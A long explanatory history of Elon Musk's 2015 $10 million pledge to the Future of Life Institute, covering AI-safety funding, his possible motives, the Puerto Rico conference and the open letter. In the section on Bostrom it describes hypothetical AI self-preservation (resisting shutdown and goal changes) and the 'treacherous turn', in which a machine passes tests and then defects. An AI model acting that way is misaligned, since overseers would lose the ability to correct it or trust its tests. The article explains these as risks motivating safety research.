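# Elon Musk's 2015 ten-million-dollar gift to the Future of Life Institute

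## Elon Musk, the Future of Life Institute and AI risk in 2014

In January 2015 Elon Musk, the chief executive of the electric-car maker Tesla Motors and the rocket company SpaceX, pledged $10 million to the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a small American nonprofit. The money was for "a global research program aimed at keeping AI beneficial to humanity", according to FLI's announcement in Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015). Volunteers ran FLI, which had held its first meeting only ten months earlier.

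### The worry about AI

AI products in 2014, such as Apple's spoken assistant Siri and early self-driving cars, each did one kind of task. The people who worried about AI were mostly worried about superintelligence, which the MIT physicist Max Tegmark defined in *Life 3.0* (2017) as general intelligence far beyond the human level. A general intelligence can pursue virtually any goal, whereas a chess program can only play chess. Tegmark is one of FLI's founders, and much of the story below relies on his book's detailed account of how the institute began, which is a founder's version of events.

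In 1965, the British mathematician Irving Good argued that a superintelligence might arrive quickly. He reasoned that designing machines is intellectual work, so a machine better than people at all intellectual work would also be better at designing machines. Its successor would be better still, and human intelligence would soon fall far behind.

According to Tegmark, the main danger is that machines could harm people without malice. He gives the example of engineers who are about to flood an anthill for a hydroelectric project. They have nothing against ants, but their plan doesn't take ants into account. A machine might also do exactly what its owner asked, with bad results. In Scientific American's *Do We Need to Prepare for the Robot Uprising?*, Tegmark imagined a passenger who tells a superintelligent car to reach the airport as fast as possible and arrives covered in vomit, with helicopters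 in pursuit.

With a powerful enough machine, a mistake of that sort might be an existential risk, meaning a risk of human extinction or of a permanent and drastic loss of humanity's prospects. A plague that killed everyone would count, but the Black Death does not, because the survivors rebuilt. AI safety research aims to make AI systems do what people want and to prevent serious harm from them. It covers both distant questions about superintelligence and nearer ones, such as how to tell when a program is about to fail.

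Many AI researchers thought the distant questions were a waste of time. Rodney Brooks, the former MIT professor behind the Roomba robotic vacuum cleaner, told Tegmark in December 2014 that he was 100% sure human-level AI would not arrive in Tegmark's lifetime. Others expected it and welcomed it. Tegmark's reply to the sceptics is that people insure their houses without expecting a fire, so a modest research budget makes sense as long as the risk is more than negligible. This argument doesn't depend on a forecast. It supports only modest budgets, but the budgets in 2014 were very modest.

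### Who worked on it, and with what money

AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) put total spending on AI safety in 2014 at $1.75 million, nearly all of it split roughly evenly between two organisations. The Future of Humanity Institute (FHI) at Oxford, led by the philosopher Nick Bostrom, mostly studied large strategic questions about humanity's future. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California, co-founded by Eliezer Yudkowsky, had its own technical agenda, which gave little weight to deep learning. Deep learning, which trains many-layered neural networks on data, was then becoming the dominant method in the rest of AI.

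The estimate is rough. It covers groups that described themselves as working on AI safety, or that other people in the field named. It leaves out ordinary computer science on topics such as verification (proving that a program meets its specification), because it was hard to judge how much of that work was relevant. A broader definition would give a bigger number. But even if the true figure was ten times higher, it would still have been less than a tenth of the $194.58 million that the US National Science Foundation spent in fiscal year 2015 on Information and Intelligent Systems, which AI Impacts' *Funding of AI Research* treats as the relevant category for AI.

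Tegmark writes that before 2015 there had been "essentially no support" for AI safety work from government funding agencies. He was explaining why FLI needed a private donor, so he had a reason to make the gap look large. The claim is most reliable for research labelled AI safety, since governments did fund mainstream computer science, some of which bears on the same problems. Private donors, including the investor Peter Thiel, provided some funding for AI safety. Thiel's giving in the area seems to have stopped before 2016, according to Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety*.

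The field lacked credibility as well as money. Tegmark recalls that talk of AI risk came mainly from a few independent thinkers, including Bostrom and Yudkowsky, who were not professional AI researchers, and that mainstream AI researchers often dismissed it as scaremongering. Many of the AI researchers he knew who did worry kept quiet for fear of looking like alarmist technophobes.

### How FLI began

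Tegmark and his wife, Meia Chita-Tegmark, came up with the idea for FLI in January 2014, while he was on tour promoting an earlier book. He had resolved that year not to complain about anything without thinking seriously about what he could do about it, and they discussed starting a nonprofit that would improve the future by steering technology well. She insisted on a cheerful name. On January 22 they had dinner in Santa Cruz with Anthony Aguirre, a physicist and old friend, and persuaded him to join. The following week Tegmark explained the plan over Skype to Jaan Tallinn, who had helped create Skype, and within an hour Tallinn had agreed to give it up to $100,000 a year. The fifth founder was Viktoriya Krakovna, a Harvard graduate student whom the others wanted to lead a team of young volunteers. Chita-Tegmark was also a graduate student, at Boston University, according to Wikipedia's *Future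 of Life Institute*.

About thirty students, professors and other people from the Boston area came to the Tegmarks' house on March 15, 2014, for FLI's first meeting. They thought FLI should pay attention to biotechnology, nuclear weapons and climate change, but broadly agreed that its first major goal should be to make AI safety research mainstream. CSER's *A new existential risk reduction organisation has launched in Cambridge, Massachusetts* (2014) reported that FLI's stated mission at its public launch in May was to "catalyze and support research and initiatives for safeguarding life". The launch panel, chaired by the actor Alan Alda, discussed personal genetics as well as AI.

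The group's first project was an op-ed. Frank Wilczek, a Nobel laureate in physics at MIT, suggested it, and Tegmark recruited two more authors, the physicist Stephen Hawking and Stuart Russell of Berkeley. Russell, whom Tegmark had not yet met, had co-written the standard textbook on AI. The New York Times and many other American newspapers turned the article down. Tegmark then posted it on his Huffington Post blog, and Arianna Huffington put it at the top of the site's front page.

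The British version, *Stephen Hawking* in The Independent, used the Johnny Depp film *Transcendence*, then in cinemas, as its starting point. Its four authors warned that dismissing highly intelligent machines because they sounded like science fiction could be "our worst mistake in history". They wrote that armies were already considering weapons that would choose their own targets, and that in the medium term AI might bring the economy both great wealth and great dislocation. They knew of no physical law that would stop machines from computing in more advanced ways than human brains do, and said the long-term impact of such AI would depend "on whether it can be controlled at all".

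The article argued that if aliens sent word that they would arrive in a few decades, nobody would just answer that the lights would be on, yet the world was preparing for AI in more or less that way. According to the article, there was little serious research on the problem outside four nonprofit institutes: FHI, MIRI, the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge, and FLI.

FLI, the last name on that list, is an odd inclusion because it was less than two months old, Tegmark was its president, and by his own account the article was its first project. Moss (2014) noted that Hawking, Russell and Tegmark also sat on CSER's advisory board, and Tallinn had helped found it. None of this makes the complaint wrong. AI Impacts tracked the funding and found almost all of the work at two institutes, fewer than the op-ed named. But the circle was small, and Musk was already loosely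 connected to it. CSER (2015) described him as one of its own advisers when it reported the gift to FLI.

The op-ed's effect is harder to judge. Tegmark says its front-page placement set off a wave of media coverage that lasted the rest of the year. It probably helped, but Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* came out the same year and contributed to the same debate. Scientific American went further and described Hawking, Musk and Bill Gates as all responding to an initiative by Tegmark, which oversimplifies Musk's case. By Tegmark's own account, FLI noticed Musk in August 2014 when he tweeted about Bostrom's book, and Tegmark then contacted him.

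### The size of the gift

FLI reported revenue of $201,329 for 2014, all from contributions, according to the tax data in ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute*. If Tallinn paid his full $100,000 that year, he supplied about half of that revenue. FLI spent $22,410, reported no salaries, and ended the year with net assets of $178,919. Musk's pledge was almost fifty times FLI's 2014 revenue and more than four hundred times its spending.

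The gift was also nearly six times what AI Impacts estimates the whole AI safety field spent in 2014. That ratio somewhat overstates the change, because FLI's grants were to run for up to three years. Spread evenly over three years, $10 million is about $3.3 million a year, a little under twice the 2014 total.

Musk's $10 million gift was small relative to his wealth. Time's *Elon Musk Made $1.1 Billion on Tuesday* (2014) put his net worth at $11.7 billion in February 2014, up almost 50% since the start of the year. The gift was less than a tenth of one percent of that. Not much of his wealth was cash, though. He owned 23% of Tesla and a stake in the solar power company SolarCity, and his fortune rose and fell with Tesla's shares. Tesla had a market value above $30 billion in 2014 but had never recorded an annual profit, according to Elkind's *Elon Musk*.

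Musk had signed the Giving Pledge, a public promise by very rich people to give away most of their wealth, in 2012 (Giving Pledge, *Elon Musk*). His known earlier gifts were much smaller than the one to FLI. In July 2014 he promised a reported $1 million to a museum on the site of the inventor Nikola Tesla's last laboratory. A cartoonist had asked him for the money in a review of a Tesla car, and Musk tweeted within hours that he would be happy to help (Kell, 2014, *Elon Musk gives Nikola Tesla a 158th birthday present*).

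Most of the public evidence about Musk's giving in those years comes from the filings of the Musk Foundation, which he and his brother Kimbal set up in 2002 with $2.5 million of Elon Musk's money. It is a private foundation, a type of charity that is usually funded by one person or family and must report its grants to the tax authorities. Quartz reviewed nearly two decades of its filings and found that it gave away an average of $493,801 a year between 2002 and 2015. That comes to about $6.9 million over fourteen years, less than Musk's single pledge to FLI. The foundation's assets had also fallen to $57,000 by the end of that period, so Musk would have had to give it more money or pay the $10 million another way.

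One such route is a donor-advised fund, an account at a public charity. The donor gives money to the charity, which then legally owns it, and the donor recommends where the charity should send it. The Musk Foundation has used these accounts heavily. Fortune (2022) reported that its largest contributions, before the eight-figure gifts of more recent years, went to donor-advised funds, where money can stay indefinitely. Gifts made through these funds are hard to trace because the charity lists its grants in public filings but does not have to identify the donor behind each one.

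The pledge to FLI was also a restricted gift, which the recipient may spend only for a stated purpose or on a stated schedule. CSER described it as funding for a worldwide grants programme, with most of the money going to technical AI research and the rest to related work in fields such as economics, law, ethics and policy. FLI could not have spent it on nuclear weapons or biotechnology, though both were within its mission. Most of the $10 million was to go to researchers elsewhere, so the comparison with the $201,329 makes FLI look richer than the gift made it. The money also did not arrive all at once. FLI reported total revenue of $2,107,287 for 2015, so at most about a fifth of the pledge could have arrived that year.

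## Why Musk gave the money

On August 2, 2014, Musk warned on Twitter that AI might be more dangerous than nuclear weapons and recommended Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), which argues at length that AI should be feared. Five months later he pledged $10 million to FLI. The simplest explanation is that he meant what he had tweeted. But Google had recently bought DeepMind, a London AI company, after Musk tried to prevent the sale, so he may have been acting against a rival. He may also have wanted the publicity.

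### Bostrom's argument

Bostrom begins by arguing that intelligence gives power. Gorillas are stronger than people, but their survival now depends mostly on what people decide, because people are better at planning and building things. A machine much better than people at both could leave people in the gorillas' position. Bostrom also thinks the step from roughly human to far superhuman ability could be quick, for reasons similar to those Irving Good gave in 1965. If so, the first project to take that step might gain a lead nobody else could close.

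Bostrom's "orthogonality thesis" is the claim that more or less any level of intelligence could go with more or less any final goal, so great intelligence need not come with good intentions. By intelligence he means skill at prediction, planning and finding means to an end, and that skill doesn't determine what the end is. His best-known example is a superintelligence whose only final goal is to make as many paperclips as possible. It might understand human morality very well and use that understanding to predict what people will do, without giving morality any weight in its own decisions.

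Some philosophers would reply that anyone who fully understood morality would act on it. Even if they are right, a machine could be dangerously good at planning without that understanding. The bigger gap is that the thesis only concerns what is possible, so someone could accept it and still expect engineers to give their machines decent goals. Bostrom doubts this because human values are very hard to write down, while crude goals are easy. A machine whose goal is to make people smile might paralyse their facial muscles into permanent grins.

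Bostrom thinks most goals, even crude ones, would lead a machine to act on a dangerously large scale, because a few intermediate aims are useful for almost any final goal. He calls this "instrumental convergence". The paperclip machine will make no more paperclips if someone switches it off, so it has a reason to prevent that. It also has a reason to stop its designers from replacing its goal with a better one, since fewer paperclips would then exist. Money, metal, energy and computing power would all help it make more. The same goes for a machine whose goal is to calculate the digits of pi. Like the engineers in Tegmark's anthill example, neither machine needs to have anything against its victims.

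Critics object that this describes only one kind of machine, a planner with a goal it can never finish. A program that answers a question and then stops has little use for a power station. Bostrom agrees that limited systems might be safer but warns that limits are harder to write than they look. If the goal is exactly a million paperclips, the machine can never be completely certain it has counted correctly, so it might keep using resources to check.

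Engineers normally make a new machine safe by trying it out and fixing what goes wrong. Bostrom argues that this method could fail with a superintelligence. While the machine was still weak, it would have a reason to behave well whatever its goals were, because its makers would correct it if it misbehaved. It would pass its tests, and then act on its real goals once nobody could stop it. Bostrom calls this the "treacherous turn". Keeping the machine off the internet might help for a while, but he doesn't expect people to indefinitely contain something far cleverer than themselves. So its makers need to know how to give it acceptable goals before they build it, which he calls the control problem.

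Bostrom's book could make a rich reader want to pay for research. People need to learn how to control a superintelligence before one is built, and nobody knows how long either will take. The AI safety field was so small in 2014 that even a modest gift could add a lot to it. Bostrom also recommends building a community of people who can work on the problem.

The argument alone isn't enough reason to donate, though. The donor also has to believe that people can do useful research on machines that don't exist yet, that a lack of money is holding them back, and that the research won't make matters worse. Someone who accepted every premise could instead lobby for regulation, try to stop a company he distrusted, or start his own laboratory. Musk did all three between late 2013 and the end of 2015.

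Musk was already worried about AI when he read *Superintelligence*, which probably gave him better reasons for the worry. His biographers date his interest to 2012, and the Christian Science Monitor's *Will the machines take over* noted that he had also recommended James Barrat's *Our Final Invention*, an earlier book on the same danger.

### From the tweet to the pledge

*Elon Musk Says Robots Could Be More Dangerous Than Nukes* (Pasick, 2014) reproduced two of Musk's tweets. In one, he called *Superintelligence* worth reading and wrote, "We need to be super careful with AI. Potentially more dangerous than nukes." In the other, he hoped that humans were not "just the biological boot loader for digital superintelligence", and added that this looked increasingly probable. A boot loader is the small program that starts a computer and then hands over to the main system. Pasick dates both tweets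 August 3, while Tegmark dates the book recommendation August 2, probably because of time zones.

The main source for what happened next is the epilogue of Tegmark's *Life 3.0*, a recipient's account written while he and Musk were allies. Tegmark says he started the epilogue in January 2017, on the flight home from an FLI conference that Musk had just attended. He admits he was starstruck on their first call, and says that when they met, Musk "radiated sincerity". His account is much more reliable on dates and emails than on Musk's motives.

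After the tweet, Tegmark, a physicist Musk had never met, contacted him about FLI's work, and they spoke by phone a few weeks later. Musk agreed to join FLI's scientific advisory board and to attend the conference FLI was planning in Puerto Rico for January. He also said he might pay for a research programme, which FLI would announce there. FLI had already been collecting research ideas from around the world and hoped, without much confidence, that somebody would fund them. Tegmark had approached Musk with a plan, which helps explain why the money went to FLI rather than to Bostrom's older and better-known institute at Oxford. CSER's *Elon Musk warns of dangers from artificial intelligence* (2014), published three days after the tweet, pointed out that press reports had named Bostrom's institute and CSER among the few centres working on these risks; the list did not include FLI.

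Musk and Tegmark met in October, when Musk came to MIT for a symposium on space. Musk appeared before more than a thousand students and told one of them that with AI "we are summoning the demon". Just afterward, he and Tegmark talked alone. That month Musk also called for governments to regulate AI, and The Christian Science Monitor quoted him saying that HAL 9000, the murderous computer in *2001: A Space Odyssey*, would be "like a puppy dog" compared with what was possible. Tegmark came away from their talk impressed. The plans were further along, but Musk had still made no firm promise of money.

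The plan nearly failed on December 27, about a week before the conference, when Musk told Tegmark by phone, "I don't think this is gonna work." He worried that a safety research programme might create a false sense of security, with reckless researchers paying lip service to safety while carrying on as before.

This is a serious objection. Suppose a company hires a few safety researchers, publishes their papers and tells the public that it has the problem under control. If their work reassures people faster than it solves the problem, the company may face less pressure to slow down than it would have with no safety research. In that case Musk's money would have made the danger worse, even if every project he paid for was good science.

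Tegmark answered by describing the benefits of making the topic mainstream and getting more AI researchers to work on it. That deals fairly well with developers who are careless because they have never thought about the risk, or because their colleagues laugh at it, but much less well with a developer who understands the risk and wants protection from criticism. Musk was apparently persuaded anyway. The call dropped before they had finished, and Musk emailed to say that the documents looked fine and that he would support the research with $5 million over three years, then added, "Maybe we should make it $10M?"

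Tegmark quotes the email, so it is the firmest evidence in the story. It contains no reason for the doubling, and Tegmark doesn't mention having asked for one. In one phone call and one short message, Musk had gone from thinking the programme wouldn't work to offering twice his own first figure. He had also been quick with money earlier in 2014, when he agreed within hours to help the Nikola Tesla museum. The $10 million was probably a round number that felt right, not a careful estimate of the risk.

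Tegmark's recollection is the only source for the call, and it presents him favourably, as the man who saved the gift over a failing phone line. But a fundraiser who wanted to flatter his programme would have little reason to invent a donor who suspected it of doing harm, so Musk's objection is probably real. It bears on each of the possible motives. Musk announced the gift on January 4, 2015, after a last-minute worry that the news would distract from a rocket launch.

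### Publicity

Publicity doesn't seem to have been Musk's main motive. FLI had banned journalists from the conference, and Musk left out the amount when he spoke. He also wanted the news kept quiet for several days, but that was to keep attention on the rocket, so it doesn't show that he was indifferent to the press. Afterwards he recorded an interview with FLI about AI safety, and he later announced the grants programme to his millions of Twitter followers.

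Still, attention is a poor explanation for $10 million. Musk's warnings were already getting into the news, and a tweet cost him nothing.

He might have cared more about his reputation than about any particular headline. Axios' *Musk casts himself as AI's good guy in testimony vs. OpenAI* (2026) described him presenting himself in court as a leading advocate of AI safety, and he may have wanted that reputation in 2014 as well. This motive is difficult to rule out, because someone who wants to look like humanity's protector will do many of the same things as someone who wants to protect humanity. The two should behave differently in private, though. On a December 27 call, Musk had an easy chance to become the field's largest donor, with a conference full of AI researchers ready to applaud him. He spent the call worrying that the money would do harm, a concern that would matter far more to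 a donor who is afraid of AI than to one who wants credit.

### Google and Larry Page

The case that rivalry motivated the gift begins with DeepMind. *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI*, an extract from Isaacson's (2023) biography of Musk, describes Musk's 2012 meeting with DeepMind's co-founder Demis Hassabis. Musk said that a colony on Mars might preserve human consciousness if a war or an asteroid destroyed civilisation. Hassabis told him to add AI to his list of threats. Musk was silent for almost a minute, and soon invested $5 million in DeepMind to monitor it. He then told his friend Larry Page, the co-founder of Google, about the company, and repeatedly raised the dangers of AI when he stayed at Page's house.

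When Musk heard at the end of 2013 that Google was about to buy DeepMind, he and the investor Luke Nosek tried to raise money to stop the deal. During a party in Los Angeles, they spent an hour in an upstairs closet talking to Hassabis over Skype. "The future of AI should not be controlled by Larry," Musk told him. They failed, and Google announced the purchase in January 2014. In *Ego, fear and money*, a New York Times investigation, Metz, Weise and colleagues (2023) put the price at $650 million and wrote that Musk profited from his shares but was angry to have lost the company. His tweet about Bostrom's book followed roughly six months later.

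Musk clearly wanted to limit Google's power over AI, and the timing of the gift fits that motive, but what the gift paid for fits much less well. Someone trying to beat Google would probably fund a competitor, or at least get some control or inside knowledge for his money. Musk paid for grants to outside researchers, and Google could learn from their published work like anyone else. Hassabis, by then running DeepMind for Google, helped to organise the Puerto Rico conference. Musk was sitting on stage with Shane Legg, another DeepMind founder, when he announced the gift.

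OpenAI, the laboratory Musk co-founded at the end of 2015, looks far more like a move against Google than the gift does. In 2024 he sued it for abandoning its charitable purpose, and in April 2026 he testified about why he had helped to start it. Aaj News' *Key takeaways from Musk's testimony at OpenAI trial* quoted him asking what the opposite of Google would be and answering, "An open-source nonprofit." He told the court that Google had all the money, computers and talent in AI at the time, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). In an interview that July, covered in The News International's *Elon Musk says OpenAI was meant to challenge Google, not dominate AI* (2026), he likewise said he had backed OpenAI to offset Google's grip on the technology.

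Musk also testified that OpenAI existed because Page had called him a "specieist", someone who favours humans over digital forms of life. If that quarrel came before the gift, it could have been a motive for the gift too, but accounts disagree on its date. Isaacson places it at Musk's birthday party in the Napa Valley in 2013. Metz and colleagues, who interviewed two of the guests, place it at his birthday party there in July 2015. Tegmark, who was also a guest, dates the party to July 18, 2015, and remembers having dinner with Page that evening before the argument began. Roytburg (2026), in *Elon Musk accuses Google co-founder of loving robots as much as people*, also reported that Musk testified to a meeting in 2015.

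The evidence for July 2015 is much better, although the two men had probably argued about AI before. Isaacson's order of events also looks doubtful elsewhere. He writes that Google set up a safety council after buying DeepMind, and that Musk decided it was worthless after one meeting, which led him to hold dinners about countering Google and to warn President Obama in May 2015. But Metz and colleagues date the council's first meeting to August 14, 2015, three months after Musk met Obama.

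If Musk's quarrel with Page took place in July 2015, it can't explain a pledge Musk made six months earlier. The two were still on good terms in 2014, when Page said in public that he would rather give his money to Musk than to charity (Fortune, 2023). Both accounts of their falling-out date it after the gift. Metz and colleagues report that they stopped speaking after the party, while Musk testified that the friendship ended when he hired Ilya Sutskever, one of Google's leading AI researchers, for OpenAI.

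This is hard to reconcile with part of Musk's testimony, at least as reporters summarised it. *Elon Musk appeared more petty than prepared* (Lopatto, 2026) reports that Musk testified he got involved in AI safety because of the conversation in which Page called him a specieist. But by July 2015 he had been warning about AI in public for almost a year and had already pledged the $10 million. He may have confused several conversations, which would be natural after a decade.

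Musk may also have made Page's position sound more extreme than it was. He testified that when he asked what would happen if AI wiped out all humans, Page said that would be fine so long as the AI survived. Tegmark sided with Musk, but his account of Page's position is milder and more reasoned. In it, Page argued that digital life was the natural next step in evolution, and that things would almost certainly go well if people let digital minds be free.

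Ashlee Vance's biography of Musk, published in May 2015, gives a better idea of what he thought about Google around the time of the gift. It describes a dinner at which Musk said he was worried about Page's work on AI. Musk considered Page a well-meaning friend, but feared that he was too optimistic and might produce something evil by accident. This is close to Bostrom's argument, with Google as the most likely place for the accident. Google seems to have made Musk's fear more urgent, but he had no AI laboratory of his own to protect in 2014, and there is little sign that competing with Google was a reason for the gift.

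### Fear of catastrophe

Musk had been talking about the danger of AI since 2012, before Google bought DeepMind and well before FLI existed, which is consistent with fear having motivated the gift. How much earlier the fear began is less certain. His lawyer Steven Molo told the jury that Musk had worried since college about computers becoming smarter than people (Michigan Public, 2026), but that was an opening statement, not evidence. According to Lopatto's summary of Musk's own testimony, he had worried since childhood. But Metz and colleagues report that Hassabis left him speechless in 2012 by suggesting that intelligent machines might follow people to Mars and destroy them there, a danger he had not thought of. He may have felt a general unease for years that became a definite fear in that conversation.

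Musk described recognisably the same worry under oath that he had tweeted about in 2014. He told the jury that AI could cure diseases and make everyone prosperous, but that "it could also kill us all", according to Courthouse News' *Musk takes the stand in AI war against Altman*. He compared AI to a very smart child who grows up beyond its parents' control, but whom they can still teach to be honest and good. Bostrom also thinks that control will ultimately depend on values, but he would reject the comparison because a child starts out with human instincts that its parents can work on, and a machine might not.

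This testimony needs discounting, because Musk was asking for more than $150 billion in damages and his case was stronger if the jury saw him as a donor who cared about safety. He had already misremembered his own donations to OpenAI, cutting the figure he claimed from $100 million to about $44.8 million in a deposition, Bizz Buzz reported. OpenAI's lead lawyer, William Savitt, also challenged the story about Obama, asking whether anyone except Musk had ever said that the meeting was about AI safety, according to Axios. Isaacson tells the same story, but he quotes Musk in support of it. The jury rejected the lawsuit in May 2026 (Tabios, 2026, *Jury rejects Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI and Sam Altman*), but it was deciding a dispute about OpenAI, and its verdict doesn't settle what Musk believed in 2014.

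The size of the gift is a problem for this explanation too. Musk thought AI might be more dangerous than nuclear weapons, yet he gave a tiny share of his wealth to make it safer, and he first offered only half that amount. This was partly because there was little to fund and little of his fortune was in cash. He also doubted that the research would help, so he might well have given a modest amount even if he was frightened, and he was trying other ways to reduce the danger at the same time. Still, the amount suggests that AI was one of many concerns he spent money on, and that he gave most of the others higher priority.

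Axios summarised Savitt's cross-examination as implying that Musk's safety concerns grew sharper whenever somebody else was in charge. This fits 2014, when Google had just taken over the company that Musk was watching. But if Musk was sincere and thought Google was careless, he would also have become more worried then. His actions in 2014 can't show which explanation is right, because he was not yet running an AI laboratory himself.

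People with reason to think badly of Musk have mostly accepted that his fear of AI is real. In a 2023 interview that Isaacson quotes, Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, called Musk a jerk but added, "I think he does really care". At the trial, Savitt did not challenge Musk's beliefs about the danger, though OpenAI could hardly have mocked a fear that it had given as a reason for its own existence. He argued that Musk had also wanted control of OpenAI and a share of the profits. The gift to FLI gave Musk neither control nor profits, since he got no shares for his $10 million and his seat was on an advisory board.

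## The announcement in January 2015 and the press coverage

On October 24, 2014, Musk spoke at MIT for about an hour and a half, mostly about space, but much of the press reported only a single answer he gave about AI. Tegmark and his colleagues at FLI took this as a warning, and about ten weeks later they kept the news of Musk's gift from journalists.

### "Summoning the demon"

MIT was celebrating the centenary of its aeronautics department. Musk took questions from the department's head, Jaime Peraire, for about half the session and from the audience for the rest, according to SpacePolicyOnline's *Elon Musk: Lipstick or a Colony on Mars?* (2014). He discussed reusable rockets, one-way trips to Mars, and whether a colony there deserved more money than cosmetics. A little over an hour in, an audience member asked whether he planned to enter the field of AI and what he thought of it in general.

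The Daily Dot's *Elon Musk compares artificial intelligence research to 'summoning the demon'* printed the whole exchange. Musk guessed that AI was probably the biggest existential threat to humanity and said he was increasingly inclined to favour some regulatory oversight. He said that with AI "we're summoning the demon", and compared its developers to the man in the stories who has a pentagram and holy water and is sure he can control the demon. Salon's *We're summoning the demon* (2014) noted that the audience laughed when he said it "doesn't work out".

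He didn't answer the part of the question about his own plans. He had already joined Mark Zuckerberg and the actor Ashton Kutcher in a $40 million investment in Vicarious, a company that wanted to build an artificial brain (Kramer, 2014, *Elon Musk: Artificial Intelligence Is Humanity's 'Biggest Existential Threat'*, Live Science).

Tegmark complains that most of the media reported only Musk's remark about "summoning the demon", generally out of context. He has a point about the emphasis. HotHardware headlined its story *Could It Be SATAN?!*, and some writers relied on other people's reports. Kedmey (2014), in *Elon Musk warns artificial intelligence is like 'summoning the demon'*, drew on the Washington Post. But Salon and The Daily Dot gave Musk's full answer, and writers interested mainly in space gave AI little or no attention. SpacePolicyOnline gave it one clause in a long article, and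 MIT News' *AeroAstro turns 100* didn't mention it.

Tegmark also makes the remark sound more incidental than it was. He recalls an off-topic question at the very end, but at least one more followed. Kramer wrote that Musk was so caught up in thinking about AI that he had to ask the next questioner to repeat herself.

Musk chose the demon metaphor, and it was a poor one for his purposes because it suggests malice, the idea that Tegmark and Bostrom most want people to drop. The rest of the story, which headline writers left out, is much closer to their view. The man with the holy water fails because he is too confident that he can control what he has summoned.

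### The Puerto Rico conference

FLI was then planning its first conference, for researchers who disagreed about the risks of AI. Tegmark thought reporters had an incentive to play up disagreement, while FLI wanted to find common ground. So FLI banned journalists and imposed the Chatham House Rule, which forbids participants from revealing who said what.

The ban was also meant to get people to come. Few AI researchers knew the hosts, who were outsiders, and the subject was controversial. FLI therefore chose a beach resort in January, made attendance free at Tallinn's expense, and gave the meeting the least alarming title it could think of, "The Future of AI: Opportunities and Challenges". It also recruited organisers whom AI researchers knew, including Google research director Peter Norvig, Eric Horvitz of Microsoft, and all three founders of DeepMind.

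According to the programme in Future of Life Institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015), guests arrived in San Juan on the evening of Friday, January 2, and left after lunch on Monday, January 5. The five sessions lasted three hours each, with time between them for discussions on the beach. The first was an overview. The second was about how to get the economic benefits of AI without too much harm to workers, and the third was about how and when anyone might build human-level AI. The last was on law and ethics, and one of its questions was what would happen if self-driving cars halved the 32,000 annual deaths on American roads but carmakers faced 16,000 lawsuits.

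Only the fourth session, on Sunday afternoon, was mainly about an intelligence explosion, the runaway improvement that Irving Good had described in 1965. It was titled "Intelligence explosion: science or fiction?" and its four speakers were Musk, Bostrom, Tallinn and the Cornell computer scientist Bart Selman. Although journalists were banned from the conference, Wired's article about it, *AI Has Arrived, and That Really Worries the World's Brightest Minds* (McMillan, 2015), opened with Musk on stage in that session.

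Tegmark reports "a remarkable consensus" that AI needed more safety research. The secrecy makes this hard to check, because nearly everything known about the discussions comes from people who were there, and Tegmark was the host. His own account does include some disagreement. Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning (training a program by rewarding it for good results), argued passionately that people should welcome digital life and let it be free. In a poll of the AI researchers present, the median guess was that human-level AI would arrive in 2055, but some thought it would take hundreds of years or more. The attendees seem to have agreed that the research was worth doing but disagreed about how worried to be.

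### The open letter

The participants also passed around an open letter, and almost all of them signed it. The letter, the Future of Life Institute's *Research Priorities for Robust and Beneficial Artificial Intelligence* (2015), is mild. The signatories observed that AI was progressing steadily and would probably affect society more and more. They thought the potential benefits were huge, so it was important to study how to get them "while avoiding potential pitfalls". According to Tegmark, "pitfalls" was the most alarmist word in the letter.

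The signatories criticised their own field only for having worked largely on techniques that were "neutral with respect to purpose". A better method for recognising faces, for example, can help a doctor or a secret police force. They wanted more research on making AI robust and beneficial, which they called "both important and timely" in their closing summary (Future of Life Institute, 2015). They named AI, economics, law, philosophy, computer security and formal methods (mathematical techniques for checking that software does what it should) as relevant fields.

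A longer document, *Research priorities for robust and beneficial artificial intelligence* (2015), gave examples of possible projects. Stuart Russell and several young FLI volunteers had prepared it before the conference, and participants suggested changes. The campaign group Stop Killer Robots noticed that its questions also covered autonomous weapons.

The letter called for research, not for anyone to stop or slow down, which made it easy to sign. A researcher who thought superintelligence was centuries away could still want self-driving cars to be robust. A signature is therefore weak evidence that the person feared a catastrophe, and better evidence that they didn't mind being publicly associated with people who feared one.

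FLI released the letter on January 11. CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) counted more than 70 signatories that day, including Russell, Norvig, Horvitz, the founders of DeepMind and Vicarious, and Tom Dietterich, the president of the main American association for AI research. Musk and Hawking had signed as well. (FLI's website now dates the letter October 28, 2015, but FLI's own notice, Galef (2015), in *AI Leaders Sign Open Letter*, has the January date.)

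Musk tweeted a link to the letter, describing the signatories as the world's top AI developers, and the public began to sign. CIO's *Tech industry wants to develop AI, smart machines sensibly* reported more than 1,000 names, Tegmark's book gives over 8,000, and FLI's page now shows 11,251. Volunteers in India and Boston worked in shifts to remove prank signatures such as "HAL 9000" and "Skynet", both hostile AIs from films. The first 70 or so names matter more than the later thousands because they show that prominent researchers were willing to sign.

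CIO's headline summarized the letter accurately, but others did not. Tegmark cites one in which Musk and Hawking signed in the hope of "Preventing Robot Uprising", illustrated with murderous terminators. His favourite article was by Erik Sofge in Popular Science, who mocked the rest of the coverage for turning a complex technology into "a carnival sideshow".

### An announcement with no sum

Musk had settled on $10 million in his December emails with Tegmark, and they planned to announce it at the conference at 7 p.m. on Sunday, January 4. Fifteen minutes before Tegmark was due to leave for the session, Musk's assistant called to say that Musk might not be able to go through with it.

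Musk explained that SpaceX was two days from a rocket launch. The company hoped to land the rocket's first stage, its large lower section, on a floating platform at sea, which nobody had done before. The SpaceX team didn't want other stories about Musk to compete with coverage of the launch. Anthony Aguirre, one of FLI's founders, pointed out that the AI researchers didn't want press attention either.

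Musk and Tegmark agreed that Musk would announce the gift without stating the amount, which would make it less newsworthy, and that Tegmark would hold everyone in the room to the Chatham House Rule. If the rocket reached the space station, the gift would stay secret for nine days, whether or not the landing worked. If it exploded on launch, Musk would need longer before the gift became public. At the end of the session, Tegmark handed Musk the microphone, and Musk said he would give a large sum to AI safety research. The audience applauded loudly.

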